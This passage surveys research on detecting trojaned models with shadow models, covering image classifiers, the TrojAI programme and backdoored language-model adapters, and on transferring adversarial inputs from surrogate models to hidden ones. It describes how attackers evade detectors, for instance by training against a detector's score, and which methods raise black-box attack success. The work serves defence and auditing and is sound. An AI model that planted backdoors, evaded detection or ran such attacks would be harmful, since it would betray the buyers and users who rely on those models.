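Here m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. With α = 0, the trigger replaces the pixels under the mask, like a sticker. With a mask of 1 everywhere and α = 0.9, the trigger is a faint tint over the whole picture, and a trigger value of 1 changes a pixel from 0.5 to 0.55.

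Each trojaned shadow gets its own random mask, pattern, transparency, target class and proportion of poisoned records. For images, the small triggers were squares from 2×2 to 5×5 pixels, placed at random positions. Because the triggers vary, the classifier has to rely on what trojaned models have in common.

Randomly chosen queries work only moderately well, since a trojaned model behaves like a clean one on most inputs. Xu and colleagues therefore tune the queries along with the classifier. They start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's errors on the shadows, and adjust the pixels to reduce those errors. The calculation requires the shadows' parameters, which the buyer has. The buyer needs only the supplied model's outputs on the finished queries.

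To test the method, they gave the attacker half of each data set and the defender 2%. On CIFAR-10, each shadow had about 1,000 images to learn from and the supplied models had 25,000. The clean shadows were only 39% accurate on new images, compared with 61% for the clean supplied models. The detector still worked, as the AUCs for sticker-like patches and blended triggers show:

| Task | Broad family, patch | Broad family, blended | Clean shadows only, patch | Clean shadows only, blended |
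|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.616 | 0.5 or lower |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.640 | 0.738 |
| Spoken commands | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.875 | 0.859 |
| Electricity use | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Film reviews | 0.892 | not applicable | 0.5 or lower | not applicable |

The last two columns show a version that needs no invented trojans, so the defender doesn't have to guess what attackers do. It trains a classifier on clean shadows alone, pushing their scores above a cutoff while making the cutoff as high as possible, and flags any model that scores below the cutoff. It worked on some tasks and failed on others, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why. One possible reason for the failures is that, without trojaned examples, the tuning has no information about which differences between models matter.

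They also excluded the attacker's exact settings from the shadow models. This precaution is weaker than it sounds, because random patterns almost never repeat anyway and both sides drew their triggers from similar ranges.

### Trojans outside the family

An attacker has no reason to use a trojan from the family that the buyer sampled. Xu and colleagues tested their detector, without retraining it, on several kinds of trojan that the family did not include:

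| Trojan the shadows did not include | AUC, digits | AUC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Five larger trigger shapes, such as a heart or a watermark | 0.967 to 0.999 | 0.894 to 0.976 |
| All-to-all: the trigger moves every class to the next one | 1.000 | 0.986 |
| Parameter attack: the attacker alters a finished model without its training data | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Latent attack: the trojan stays dormant until the buyer fine-tunes the model | 0.991 | 0.928 |

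A new trigger shape, goal or planting method did not by itself let the attacker evade detection. These results suggest that different kinds of trojans change a model's outputs in similar ways.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, trained all their trojaned shadow models with a single kind of attack. Their method, BProm, uses visual prompting, which makes a trained classifier do a new task without changing its parameters. It shrinks each picture from the new task, surrounds it with a border of adjustable pixels, and tunes the border to make the classifier sort the new pictures correctly. Huang and colleagues argue that this is harder with a trojaned classifier because the trojan gives inputs from every class a short route to the target class, which distorts the boundaries between classes. In their experiments, accuracy on the new task fell as the trigger grew or as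 the attacker poisoned more of the data.

The defender tunes a border for each shadow and for the supplied model, then trains a classifier on the shadows' outputs for the bordered pictures. The defender tunes the supplied model's border by trial and error, since queries alone don't reveal whether to raise or lower each pixel's value. Ten clean and ten trojaned shadows, trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, gave an AUC of 1.0 on each of eight attacks. With one shadow of each kind, the AUC for one blended attack was 0.67.

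The perfect scores come from tests on 30 clean and 30 trojaned models each. A detector that flags none of 30 clean models could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as 10%. When the attacker poisoned 5% of the CIFAR-10 data with a blended trigger, BProm's AUC was only 0.61, although the trojan worked more than 99% of the time. The AUC rose to 0.93 at 10% poisoning and 1.0 at 20%. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that BProm struggles with all-to-all trojans, because these give the attacker more control over how the boundaries are distorted. Xu and colleagues' detector caught these trojans easily. Using one kind of trojan saves a great deal of training, but it makes the detector depend on a theory of how trojans work, and some trojans don't fit it.

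An attacker who knows the detector is a more serious threat. Xu and colleagues gave such an attacker the classifier's parameters and the tuned queries. The attacker added the detector's score to the quantity that training minimises, so the model learned its task, its trojan and how to pass the detector at the same time. This always defeated the detector, with negligible loss of accuracy.

The countermeasure gives the classifier random parameters for each check, leaves them fixed, and tunes only the queries. The same shadows can be reused, so this adds little computation. Against an attacker who trained a model to fool a random classifier of their own, the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across the nine combinations of task and trigger. An attacker who trained against hundreds of random classifiers at once would be a harder test. A buyer should also keep the shadows, queries and classifier secret.

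### When the supplier trains differently

The supplier can also evade detection by accident, by training a model for longer than the detector was designed to handle. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) re-ran Xu and colleagues' code with ordinary patch and blended triggers and found two problems that the published AUCs did not show.

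One problem was the threshold. A buyer with a single model needs a cutoff score, and Qiu and colleagues set it at the median score of the shadow models. In one CIFAR-10 run the cutoff was −2.64, but the median score of the test models was about 3. A cutoff that low classifies nearly every model as trojaned. Across ten detectors, five for each of two data sets, accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5%, about the same as guessing. The detectors could rank trojaned models above clean ones, but the shadow models' scores did not provide a usable cutoff.

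The other problem, training length, affected the ranking too. Xu and colleagues had trained their test models for only four passes over the data. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 test models for eight passes and left the trojaned ones at four, the AUC for patch triggers fell from 0.96 to 0.50. They then trained 40 models of a larger design, VGG11, until accuracy levelled off at about 80%. The AUC was 0.43, and it fell to 0.13 when the clean models had twice as many passes as the trojaned ones, meaning that the clean model looked more suspicious in 87% of pairs. The VGG11 test also changed the architecture, while the eight-pass test changed only the length of training.

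Qiu and colleagues concluded that the detector was partly measuring how thoroughly the model had been trained. This explains why it did so well on unfamiliar trojans. The clean and trojaned models in those tests had similar training, so the detector never had to tell a trojan from a longer training run. A buyer could vary the training length, batch size and amount of data across the shadow models, as well as the trojan, then check the threshold on shadow models whose settings the classifier had not seen. That would reduce the problem, though nobody in these studies tested it.

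Qiu and colleagues also objected that the shadows take too long to train. They estimated that training the 4,096 shadows takes 14 hours, while fully training a ResNet-50 takes about an hour, so the buyer might as well train the model. This argument holds for a buyer who has plenty of data and needs only one model, but not for a buyer with 2% of the data or a marketplace that checks thousands of models for the same task.

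Detectors that don't use shadow models can also miss trojans. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest trigger that would push inputs into each class and flags the model if one class needs an unusually small one. Its anomaly index divides that trigger's distance from the median size by the typical distance from the median, then by a constant of about 1.48. With two classes, both triggers are equally far from the median, so the index is always 0.67. Because the threshold is 2, Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model.

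### Different data and different architectures

In *TRIGS*, Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2024) tested what happens when the defender has less data than the attacker, different data, and the wrong architecture. Their main experiments use the supplied model's parameters, though they report that the method also works with queries alone. For each class, the method starts with a random picture and changes the pixels to minimise the model's score for that class, then does the same to maximise it. The 20 pictures from a ten-class model form its signature. A second classifier learns from the shadows' signatures to recognise a trojaned model.

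A trigger should leave traces in these pictures because it strongly affects the scores. If the aim is to lower the score for "cat" and the trigger makes the model answer "dog", the easiest change may be to draw something like the trigger. The low-score pictures were much more useful than the high-score ones, with an AUC of 0.96 versus 0.60 on CIFAR-10. To handle tasks with many classes, Hussein and colleagues replaced the signature with statistics for each pixel position, such as its average and range across all the pictures.

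They split Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes, into separate parts for the two sides:

| | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the training pictures | 50% | 4% to 10%, none shared with the attacker |
| Models | 200 ResNet10 and 200 VGG16 | 1,000 ResNet10 shadows for each share |
| Trojaned | half | half |
| Poisoned pictures in a trojaned model's data | 2% | 5% |

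Every trojaned model had its own random 8×8 trigger. The defender had to poison a larger share of the data because a trojan is harder to plant with so little of it.

When the supplied models were ResNet10, like the shadows, the detector performed very well with 6% of the pictures, or about 30 per class. When they were VGG16, the AUC was between about 0.8 and 0.9. The architecture therefore mattered more than the amount of data, at least when the defender had more than 6% of the pictures. Reducing the number of shadows from 1,000 to 250 barely hurt performance, especially when the defender had at least 8% of the pictures, but 100 shadows gave worse results.

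The split is a much stricter test of transfer than a shared pool, and the experiment shows that a detector can transfer to new data and, less well, to a new architecture. But all the triggers on both sides were small coloured patches from one random generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a new kind of trojan.

Xu and colleagues had obtained similar figures for architectures the detector had not seen in training. They used six network designs for telling cats from dogs, held out each in turn, and trained 64 shadows of each of the other five. The AUC on the held-out design ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. With only 32 test models of each design, an AUC near 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between designs could be chance. Changing the data source usually had a smaller effect than changing the architecture. Detectors built from shadows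 trained on a different collection of digits had AUCs of at least 0.99, while replacing CIFAR-10 with hand-picked Tiny ImageNet classes gave 0.83 for patch triggers and 0.94 for blended triggers.

BProm's AUC did not drop in a comparable test with ResNet-18 shadows and MobileNetV2 supplied models, where it was 1.0 on all three attacks. This may be because BProm measures how hard a model is to repurpose, but the test covers only one pair of convolutional designs. A buyer who doesn't know how the supplier's training differed from the shadows' should expect an AUC closer to 0.8 or 0.9 than to 1.

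### Sealed tests in the TrojAI programme

Through its TrojAI programme, the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran the largest test of trojan detectors. Reese and colleagues report that the test team built 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned, for tasks from image classification to malware detection. Each detection round typically had three sets of models. The public training set was labelled, so every team could use its models as shadows. NIST kept the test set on its own servers and ran the teams' software there. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

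In the round that the programme checked for overfitting, detectors often did better on the public models than on the sealed ones, so the teams had overfitted to their shadow models. They had not overfitted to the test set, because the detectors did about equally well on the test and holdout sets.

Detectors also transferred poorly between three rounds of image classifiers. One team's detectors did well on the third round's models but badly on those of the second and fourth. Another team's detectors became more general with each round, after exposure to more kinds of model. None of its third-round detectors did well on the fourth round's models, but some of its fourth-round detectors did well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's. These results are evidence for sampling shadow models from a broad family, but they also support the objection that a detector may fail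 on models outside that family.

Many entries used weight analysis, which trains a classifier on statistics of the shadows' parameters instead of their outputs. In seven rounds, one such method had AUCs of 0.99, 0.75, 0.99, 0.95, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.72. It worked best on small models, because an attacker can spread a trojan over many tiny parameter changes in a large one. As models grew, trigger inversion, which searches for the trigger, became arguably the most successful approach.

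The programme's scoring also hid the threshold problem. At first it scored the probabilities that detectors assigned, penalising confident mistakes, but even fairly accurate detectors gave poorly calibrated probabilities. One team got the best score in its round with an entry that only answered 0 or 0.92, although another of its entries was better at separating clean models from trojaned ones. The programme then switched to AUC, which measures separation more directly but not whether a buyer could set a working threshold.

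Trojans will also be much rarer among the models a buyer checks than in these tests, where half the models have them. This lowers precision, just as it does when members are rare. If 1% of the models on a marketplace are trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging 5% of clean models, only about 15% of the models it flags will have planted trojans. Some of the other flagged models may have what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are accidental shortcuts learned from the data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these too, but they are not evidence of tampering.

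### Language models

Shadows of a full-size language model are too expensive for most buyers, and few labelled examples are available. The TrojAI programme released only 12 labelled models in one language-model round and 11 in another, compared with 1,000 or more in its early image rounds. Reese and colleagues conclude that securing large language models remains an unsolved problem.

Adapters are a more promising target. A LoRA adapter is a small set of matrices that changes the behaviour of a public base model, so a tester can make many of them with little compute. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studied adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. It measured the size of the change each adapter makes at 196 places in the model, and simple statistics of those sizes perfectly separated clean from trojaned adapters. A second detector, which queries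 the model, works only if its test inputs contain tokens similar to the unknown trigger. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation on held-out benchmarks for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but it leaves testing against attackers who know the detector to future work.

Adapters are easier to check because they contain only the changes to a known base model. Reese and colleagues found the same advantage for models fine-tuned from one source, whose changes stand out against the original. But the size of a change also depends on how long the adapter was trained, and the Qwen result comes from a single group of adapters. Given Qiu and colleagues' findings, a buyer should check that the detector doesn't flag clean adapters just because they had more training.

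Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, argue that buyers of whole language models will rarely have a trusted clean model to compare with. They built about 800 trojaned models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with clean versions trained without the poisoned examples. They asked whether a defender who knows which behaviour to fear, such as answering harmful requests, can find the trigger in a single model, and did not use the clean versions to train a detector.

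Three methods that optimise a prompt step by step never found the planted trigger. Instead, they found general jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety training. Trying candidates one at a time worked wherever the trojan was effective. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour, but they had put the real trigger on the list. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10 billion ordered pairs, so trying every two-token trigger would be impractical.

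No method found every trojan. But Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning often left a model vulnerable to jailbreaks in general, which a buyer can test for without knowing the trigger. Poor safety training can have the same effect, so a model that fails this test needs closer inspection but isn't necessarily trojaned.

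## Predicting whether adversarial inputs transfer to a hidden model

An adversarial input is an ordinary input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The usual definition limits the size of the change to ε. If a model classifies the picture x correctly, then x + δ is adversarial when δ is no larger than ε and the model classifies x + δ differently. For pictures, ε is often the most that any pixel may change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A limit of 4 is very strict, and a limit of 16 makes models much easier to fool.

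An adversarial input transfers when it also fools a model other than the one used to make it. An outsider can therefore make adversarial inputs for a hidden model using shadow models, which papers on this subject usually call surrogate or substitute models.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017). They had MetaMind, Amazon and Google train models for them, then trained shadows on the labels those models returned. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the adversarial inputs made with the shadows, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. The shadows for Amazon and Google were only logistic regressions.

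### Why an input that fools the shadows often fools the hidden model

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each class, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. An adversarial input lies just across a boundary from the original input. It transfers if the hidden model also has a boundary between the two (Katzir and Elovici, 2021, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*). Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar boundaries, so adversarial inputs often transfer.

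An adversarial input is also more likely to transfer if it goes well past the shadow's boundary than if it barely crosses it. Suppose that, in some direction, the shadow's boundary is 3 units from the picture and the hidden model's is 4. A change of 3.1 units in that direction fools only the shadow, while a change of 5 fools both.

Katzir and Elovici attribute the position of a model's decision boundary to the training data, the learning algorithm and chance. Where training data is sparse, the boundary stays roughly where the random initial weights put it. An outsider may be able to copy the data and the algorithm, but not those weights.

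The owner of a deployed model can measure the risk from transferred attacks without giving anyone else access to the model. The owner makes adversarial versions of test pictures using only shadow models that an outsider could train or download, runs them through the deployed model, and counts the new mistakes. Suppose the model classifies 920 of 1,000 pictures correctly and misclassifies 400 of the altered versions, including all 80 pictures it got wrong before. The attack's success rate is 320 out of 920, or about 35%, rather than 40%, because the 80 earlier mistakes don't count.

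The owner could also attack the model directly using its parameters. That usually succeeds far more often, but it doesn't show what someone without the parameters could do.

### Identical training, different random weights

To isolate the effect of random initial weights, Katzir and Elovici trained 102 copies of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on the same CIFAR-10 data, varying only those weights. Two copies served as shadows and 100 as hidden models. For each of 100 pictures, the researchers made 100 adversarial versions with each shadow, using the same settings for both so that every version from one shadow had a counterpart from the other.

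They then checked how often the two counterparts had the same result on the hidden models. They counted a result as untargeted transfer if the hidden model gave any wrong answer, and as targeted transfer if it gave the same wrong answer as the shadow.

| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over all inputs | 80% | 82% |
| Agreement after leaving out inputs that fooled no hidden model | 27% | 14% |

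Most of the agreement in the first row came from inputs that failed with both shadows. The untargeted figures imply that about 725 of every 1,000 pairs fooled no hidden model, 75 fooled at least one and had matching results, and 200 had different results. So even a shadow with the right architecture, data and settings is poor at predicting which particular inputs will work.

The average success rate is easier to estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on the choice of pictures. In a similar experiment with one VGG-19 shadow, an adversarial input fooled 36% of the hidden models on average. That share had a standard deviation of 45 percentage points across all 10,000 inputs, but only 19 among versions of the same picture. The 10,000 inputs came from only 100 pictures, so the 36% has a standard error of four or five percentage points. An owner should spend computation on more pictures before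 making more versions of each one.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that it is practically impossible to predict whether a given input will fool a given hidden model. That is fair for someone with one shadow model, but their figures suggest that someone with many could do better. Suppose an input fools a share q of all the models that the same training recipe could produce. An outsider could estimate q by trying the input on dozens of spare shadows. If the average success rate across inputs is m, the results on a single hidden model have a variance of m(1 − m). Knowing q for every input would explain a portion of that equal to the variance of q.

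In Katzir and Elovici's experiment on handwritten digits, m was 0.08 and q had a standard deviation of 0.18, so q would explain 0.032 of a variance of 0.074, or 44%. Their VGG-19 figures give 88%, which seems too high because most inputs would have to fool either nearly all the hidden models or nearly none. They may have calculated the standard deviation differently. Even 44% would make it possible to predict transfer to some extent, though with considerable uncertainty.

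This matters more when failure would have serious consequences for the attacker. Katzir and Elovici describe someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. A spammer who can send thousands of altered messages can tolerate failures, so the average rate is the right measure of risk for that kind of attacker.

The digit experiment also shows that a shadow's adversarial inputs can transfer better to a different kind of model than to models like the shadow. Inputs made with a convolutional network as the shadow fooled an average of 8% of 100 convolutional networks trained in the same way, but 74% of 100 random forests. The correlation between an input's success on the two kinds of model was only 0.24. An owner who tests one architecture and then deploys another would have to repeat the test.

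### When the data and classes differ

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that an outsider is more likely to know what kind of model a company uses than what data it used. The outsider may not even know which classes the model sorts inputs into. One of their examples is a hospital model that grades pain from patients' faces. A patient seeking drugs might want to fool it, but would have to guess how the hospital divides pain into levels.

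Richards and colleagues trained pairs of models with the same architecture, using one as the shadow and the other as the hidden model. They varied the fraction of classes the two models had in common and the fraction of training pictures they had in common within those classes. Each model always trained on half of the full data set. The researchers repeated each combination five times and measured the attack's success by how far the hidden model's accuracy fell on the shared classes.

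One would expect success to rise with both kinds of overlap, but it did so on only two of the four data sets:

| Data set | Classes | Correlation of success with shared classes | Correlation of success with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the negative correlations. Shared data seems to matter more when there are many classes, but four data sets are too few to establish a rule. A correlation also measures only a straight-line trend, so it can miss patterns like the one on Mini-ImageNet, where success was higher with 50% of classes and 75% of data shared than with any neighbouring combination.

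On the two data sets with 100 classes, results also varied more between runs when the models had fewer classes in common. This may be partly because the test used only the shared classes. With only two shared classes, the result depends heavily on whether they are similar, such as two breeds of dog, or very different, such as a dog and an aeroplane.

Richards and colleagues got steadier results by hiding random subsets of the shadow's classes while making each adversarial input and averaging over the subsets. Success then barely depended on the number of shared classes and rose with the share of data in common, as expected. They suggest that an owner use this method to test only the case of few shared classes and no shared data. This gives a rough lower bound on an outsider's success and takes less than a twentieth of the work of testing every combination. On the full ImageNet collection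 they could do only one run, and its results were more erratic.

They also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs to a model's training data to make it harder to fool. When they trained both the shadow and hidden models this way, the hidden model's advantage over an ordinary one shrank as the shadow and hidden models shared fewer classes. At worst, the hidden model was 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than the ordinary model. An owner who tests an adversarially trained model only with shadows that have all the same classes could therefore overestimate its protection.

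### The hidden model as a random draw

If chance partly determines the hidden model's boundaries, an outsider can treat that model as a random draw from all the models its training could have produced. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020) develop this view in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*. They assume the outsider knows the architecture, the training data and the penalty on large parameters, but not the final weights θ, which depend partly on chance.

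They argue that the final weights follow approximately the posterior distribution p(θ | D), which gives the probability of each set of weights in light of the training data D. The input x′ most likely to fool an unseen model is then the one that minimises the average probability of the correct answer y over this distribution. Nobody can calculate that average exactly for a neural network, but S shadows drawn from the distribution give an estimate:

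average of p(y | x′, θ) ≈ (1/S) × [p(y | x′, θ₁) + … + p(y | x′, θ_S)].

Using several shadows helps because an input made with only one may depend on a quirk of that shadow's boundary. An input that lowers the average across them has to work on most of the shadows, so it is more likely to depend on something that all models trained this way have in common. As with membership inference, more shadows improve the estimate of the average but do not remove the uncertainty about the particular model the owner trained.

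If the outsider doesn't know the architecture, they treat it as another random variable and also average across the candidate architectures, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Gubri and colleagues gave all the candidates equal weight.

They drew their shadows from a single training run for each architecture. The run repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, adds noise, and saves versions along the way. On ImageNet, this yielded nine versions for the same amount of training as one ordinary shadow. In the test, they left out one architecture, made adversarial inputs with the other four, and tried the inputs on the missing one. The table shows success rates when the limit applied to each pixel:

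| Hidden architecture | One ordinary shadow for each other architecture | Nine saved versions for each |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 92.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.0% | 90.9% |
| MNASNet | 82.3% | 95.9% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 49.7% | 79.4% |

An owner who tested EfficientNet-B0 with one shadow for each of the other architectures would have estimated the risk at about 50%, but an outsider with the same training budget could reach 79%.

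Nine versions saved from one training run are less effective than nine separately trained shadows. In ImageNet tests with a known architecture, it took four to six separate shadows, and 2.5 to 3.5 times the computation, to match the success of the saved versions. In some CIFAR-10 tests, such as one with a VGG-16 hidden model, four separate shadows per architecture did better than saved versions (59.8% against 49.2%), but they needed four times as much training.

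The theory assumes that ordinary training behaves roughly like a draw from the posterior, which Gubri and colleagues treat as an unproven empirical finding. It also assumes that the hidden model comes from the same distribution as the shadows.

### Which shadows to combine

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dropped that last assumption. It split an input's expected failure on hidden models into its expected failure on shadows plus a gap between the two populations. It also proved an upper bound on the gap, and this bound grows with how differently the two populations respond to inputs that fool the shadows. Adding more shadows that are similar to each other can't close the gap. The bound suggests choosing shadows that differ in how they can be fooled.

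They sorted image classifiers into four groups by two properties. One was architecture family, either convolutional networks or metaformers (transformers and similar designs). The other was training method, either ordinary or adversarial. Their shadows came from five architectures that covered all four groups, with 40 saved versions of each, and their hidden models were 31 other ImageNet classifiers. The limit was 4 out of 255. They then removed each group from the shadows in turn:

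| Hidden models | Success with all shadows | Success without shadows from the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Metaformer, ordinary training | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Convolutional, adversarial training | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Metaformer, adversarial training | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that training method matters more than architecture family, because removing one family usually lowered success on the other family with the same training method, whereas removing ordinary models had little effect on success against adversarially trained ones, and vice versa. So shadows of one family can partly stand in for the other, but shadows with one training method can't stand in for those with the other. The researchers advise anyone who can train only a few shadows to mix training methods before mixing families.

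The advice is sensible for someone who knows neither the hidden model's family nor how it was trained. But the table shows that family can matter a great deal. Success on ordinarily trained convolutional networks fell by 32.5 points when the set had no shadows of that kind, even though it still included ordinarily trained metaformers. An owner who knows that the deployed model had ordinary training should still include shadows from that model's family.

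Halving the number of shadows in any one group made little difference, but removing all of them made predictions worse. ConvNeXt, a convolutional architecture that borrows features from transformers, worked about as well alone as separate shadows from the two ordinary groups.

### Using a changing subset of the shadows

Making an adversarial input takes several small steps, and the usual method runs every shadow at every step, which limits most studies to fewer than five shadows. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept the number of shadows per step fixed but changed which ones they used. They drew four at random from 20 public ImageNet classifiers for each of ten steps, so each picture took 40 model runs instead of the 200 needed to run all 20 classifiers at every step.

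They tested the inputs on eight hidden models: two convolutional networks, two transformers and four models with defences. These are the results for one common method of making the inputs:

| Shadows used | Relative cost | Average success | Success on ViT-B, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 1 | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| A changing 4 of the 20 | 1 | 88.4% | 77.3% |
| All 20 at every step | 5 | 93.2% | 85.5% |

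The changing subset closed about three quarters of the gap between using four shadows and using 20, without extra computation. The gain averaged 8.5 points over eight methods and was smaller with stronger methods, where the fixed four already did well. Four methods that combine a fixed set of shadows in more complicated ways reached 73.2% to 80.4% in the same setting. They took 9 to 93 minutes for 1,000 pictures, compared with 5.9 minutes for the changing subset, and used more memory.

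Success kept rising as the researchers increased the number of available classifiers from four to 20, then levelled off towards 40. Mixing families also helped slightly. Four shadows from different families averaged 78.5%, compared with 65.6% to 76.5% for four from a single family.

These rates are much higher than those of Zheng and colleagues mainly because the limit was 16 out of 255 instead of 4. Success rates from studies with different limits aren't comparable.

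Yang and colleagues also tried their inputs on two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They asked for a one-word label and counted a success when it differed from the label for the original picture. On 100 pictures, inputs made with the changing subset succeeded 52 times with Qwen and 50 times with ChatGLM, against 40 and 39 for the fixed four. Some of these successes may not be real mistakes, because a model might call the same animal a "snail" one time and a "mollusc" the next. An owner running this test should also measure how often the label changes when pictures are altered harmlessly by the same amount.

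### Model versions between which attacks transfer poorly

If adversarial inputs transfer because models have similar decision boundaries, a supplier could reduce transfer by training versions of a model whose boundaries differ. Abdelnabi and Fritz (2021), in *'What's in the box?!'*, propose giving each customer a random version, so that someone who learns to fool one gains little against the others. The supplier could also hold versions back and release a new one when attacks on the current one become frequent.

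They trained between three and eight versions of a small residual network together on CIFAR-10. As well as the usual classification loss, the training minimised a penalty for each pair of versions i and j:

max(loss of i on a picture changed to fool j − loss of i on the original picture, 0).

The penalty is zero when a change aimed at version j does not harm version i. Another penalty discouraged the versions from being sensitive to changes in the same direction, but used alone it was less effective with more than two versions.

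Attacks transferred much less between these versions than between models produced by an earlier method that encourages a set of models to make different predictions. As a set, these versions also had higher average accuracy under attack than an adversarially trained set, and they kept their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

The average includes attacks on the version that the attacker holds, which usually succeed. If an attack always fools that version and fools each of the others with probability t, it fools a randomly chosen one of n versions with probability (1 + (n − 1)t)/n. With eight versions, cutting t from 60% to 10% would lower this probability from 65% to about 21%. With three versions and t at 10%, it would still be 40%. The defence therefore works better with more versions, but an attacker who collects several of them can look for inputs that fool them all.

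The main attacker that Abdelnabi and Fritz consider has full access to one of the versions, but an outsider could instead train independent shadows. The penalty applies only to changes made with the other versions in the set, so low transfer between versions doesn't imply low transfer from an outsider's shadows, which the supplier would have to measure separately.

### Why a low transfer rate is weak evidence of safety

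As with a privacy audit, a transfer test can show that a model is vulnerable but not that it is safe, because the measured success rate is only a lower bound on what a stronger attacker could achieve.

Zheng and colleagues tested many published methods with the same five shadow models and the same limit of 4 out of 255. Average success over the 31 hidden models was 22.2% with the simplest method and 45.1% with the best of the older ones. Adding saved versions of the shadows and combining their own method with an older one raised it to 51.2%. An owner who tested only the simplest method would have reported less than half of that highest success rate.

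The difference was even larger when the aim was to produce a particular wrong answer. Against adversarially trained convolutional networks, nine of the 20 methods had a 0.0% success rate, even with a looser limit of 16, while one older method reached 13.3% with the same five shadows. Zero successes in such a test can mean that the test was too weak.

Katzir and Elovici's low figure of 8% for handwritten digits also comes from one method, which by design leaves its inputs very close to the shadow model's decision boundary. Inputs that went further across the boundary, within the same limit, might have transferred more often. Their result is good evidence that luck matters, but not a general estimate of the risk.

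An owner can get a tighter lower bound by trying several methods and counting a picture as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. If three methods fool the model on 15%, 20% and 25% of pictures, the combined figure is between 25% and 60%, depending on how much their successes overlap. A direct attack using the model's parameters is worth including, since an outsider might find the same changes by a different route or obtain a copy of the model.

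Some defences put an upper bound on the risk by mathematically guaranteeing that no change below a certain size will alter the answer. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes. One of the hidden models that Yang and colleagues attacked used randomized smoothing, a defence of this type. With changes limited to 16 out of 255, their attacks on it succeeded 59.6% of the time using a fixed set of four shadows and 82.9% using all 20.
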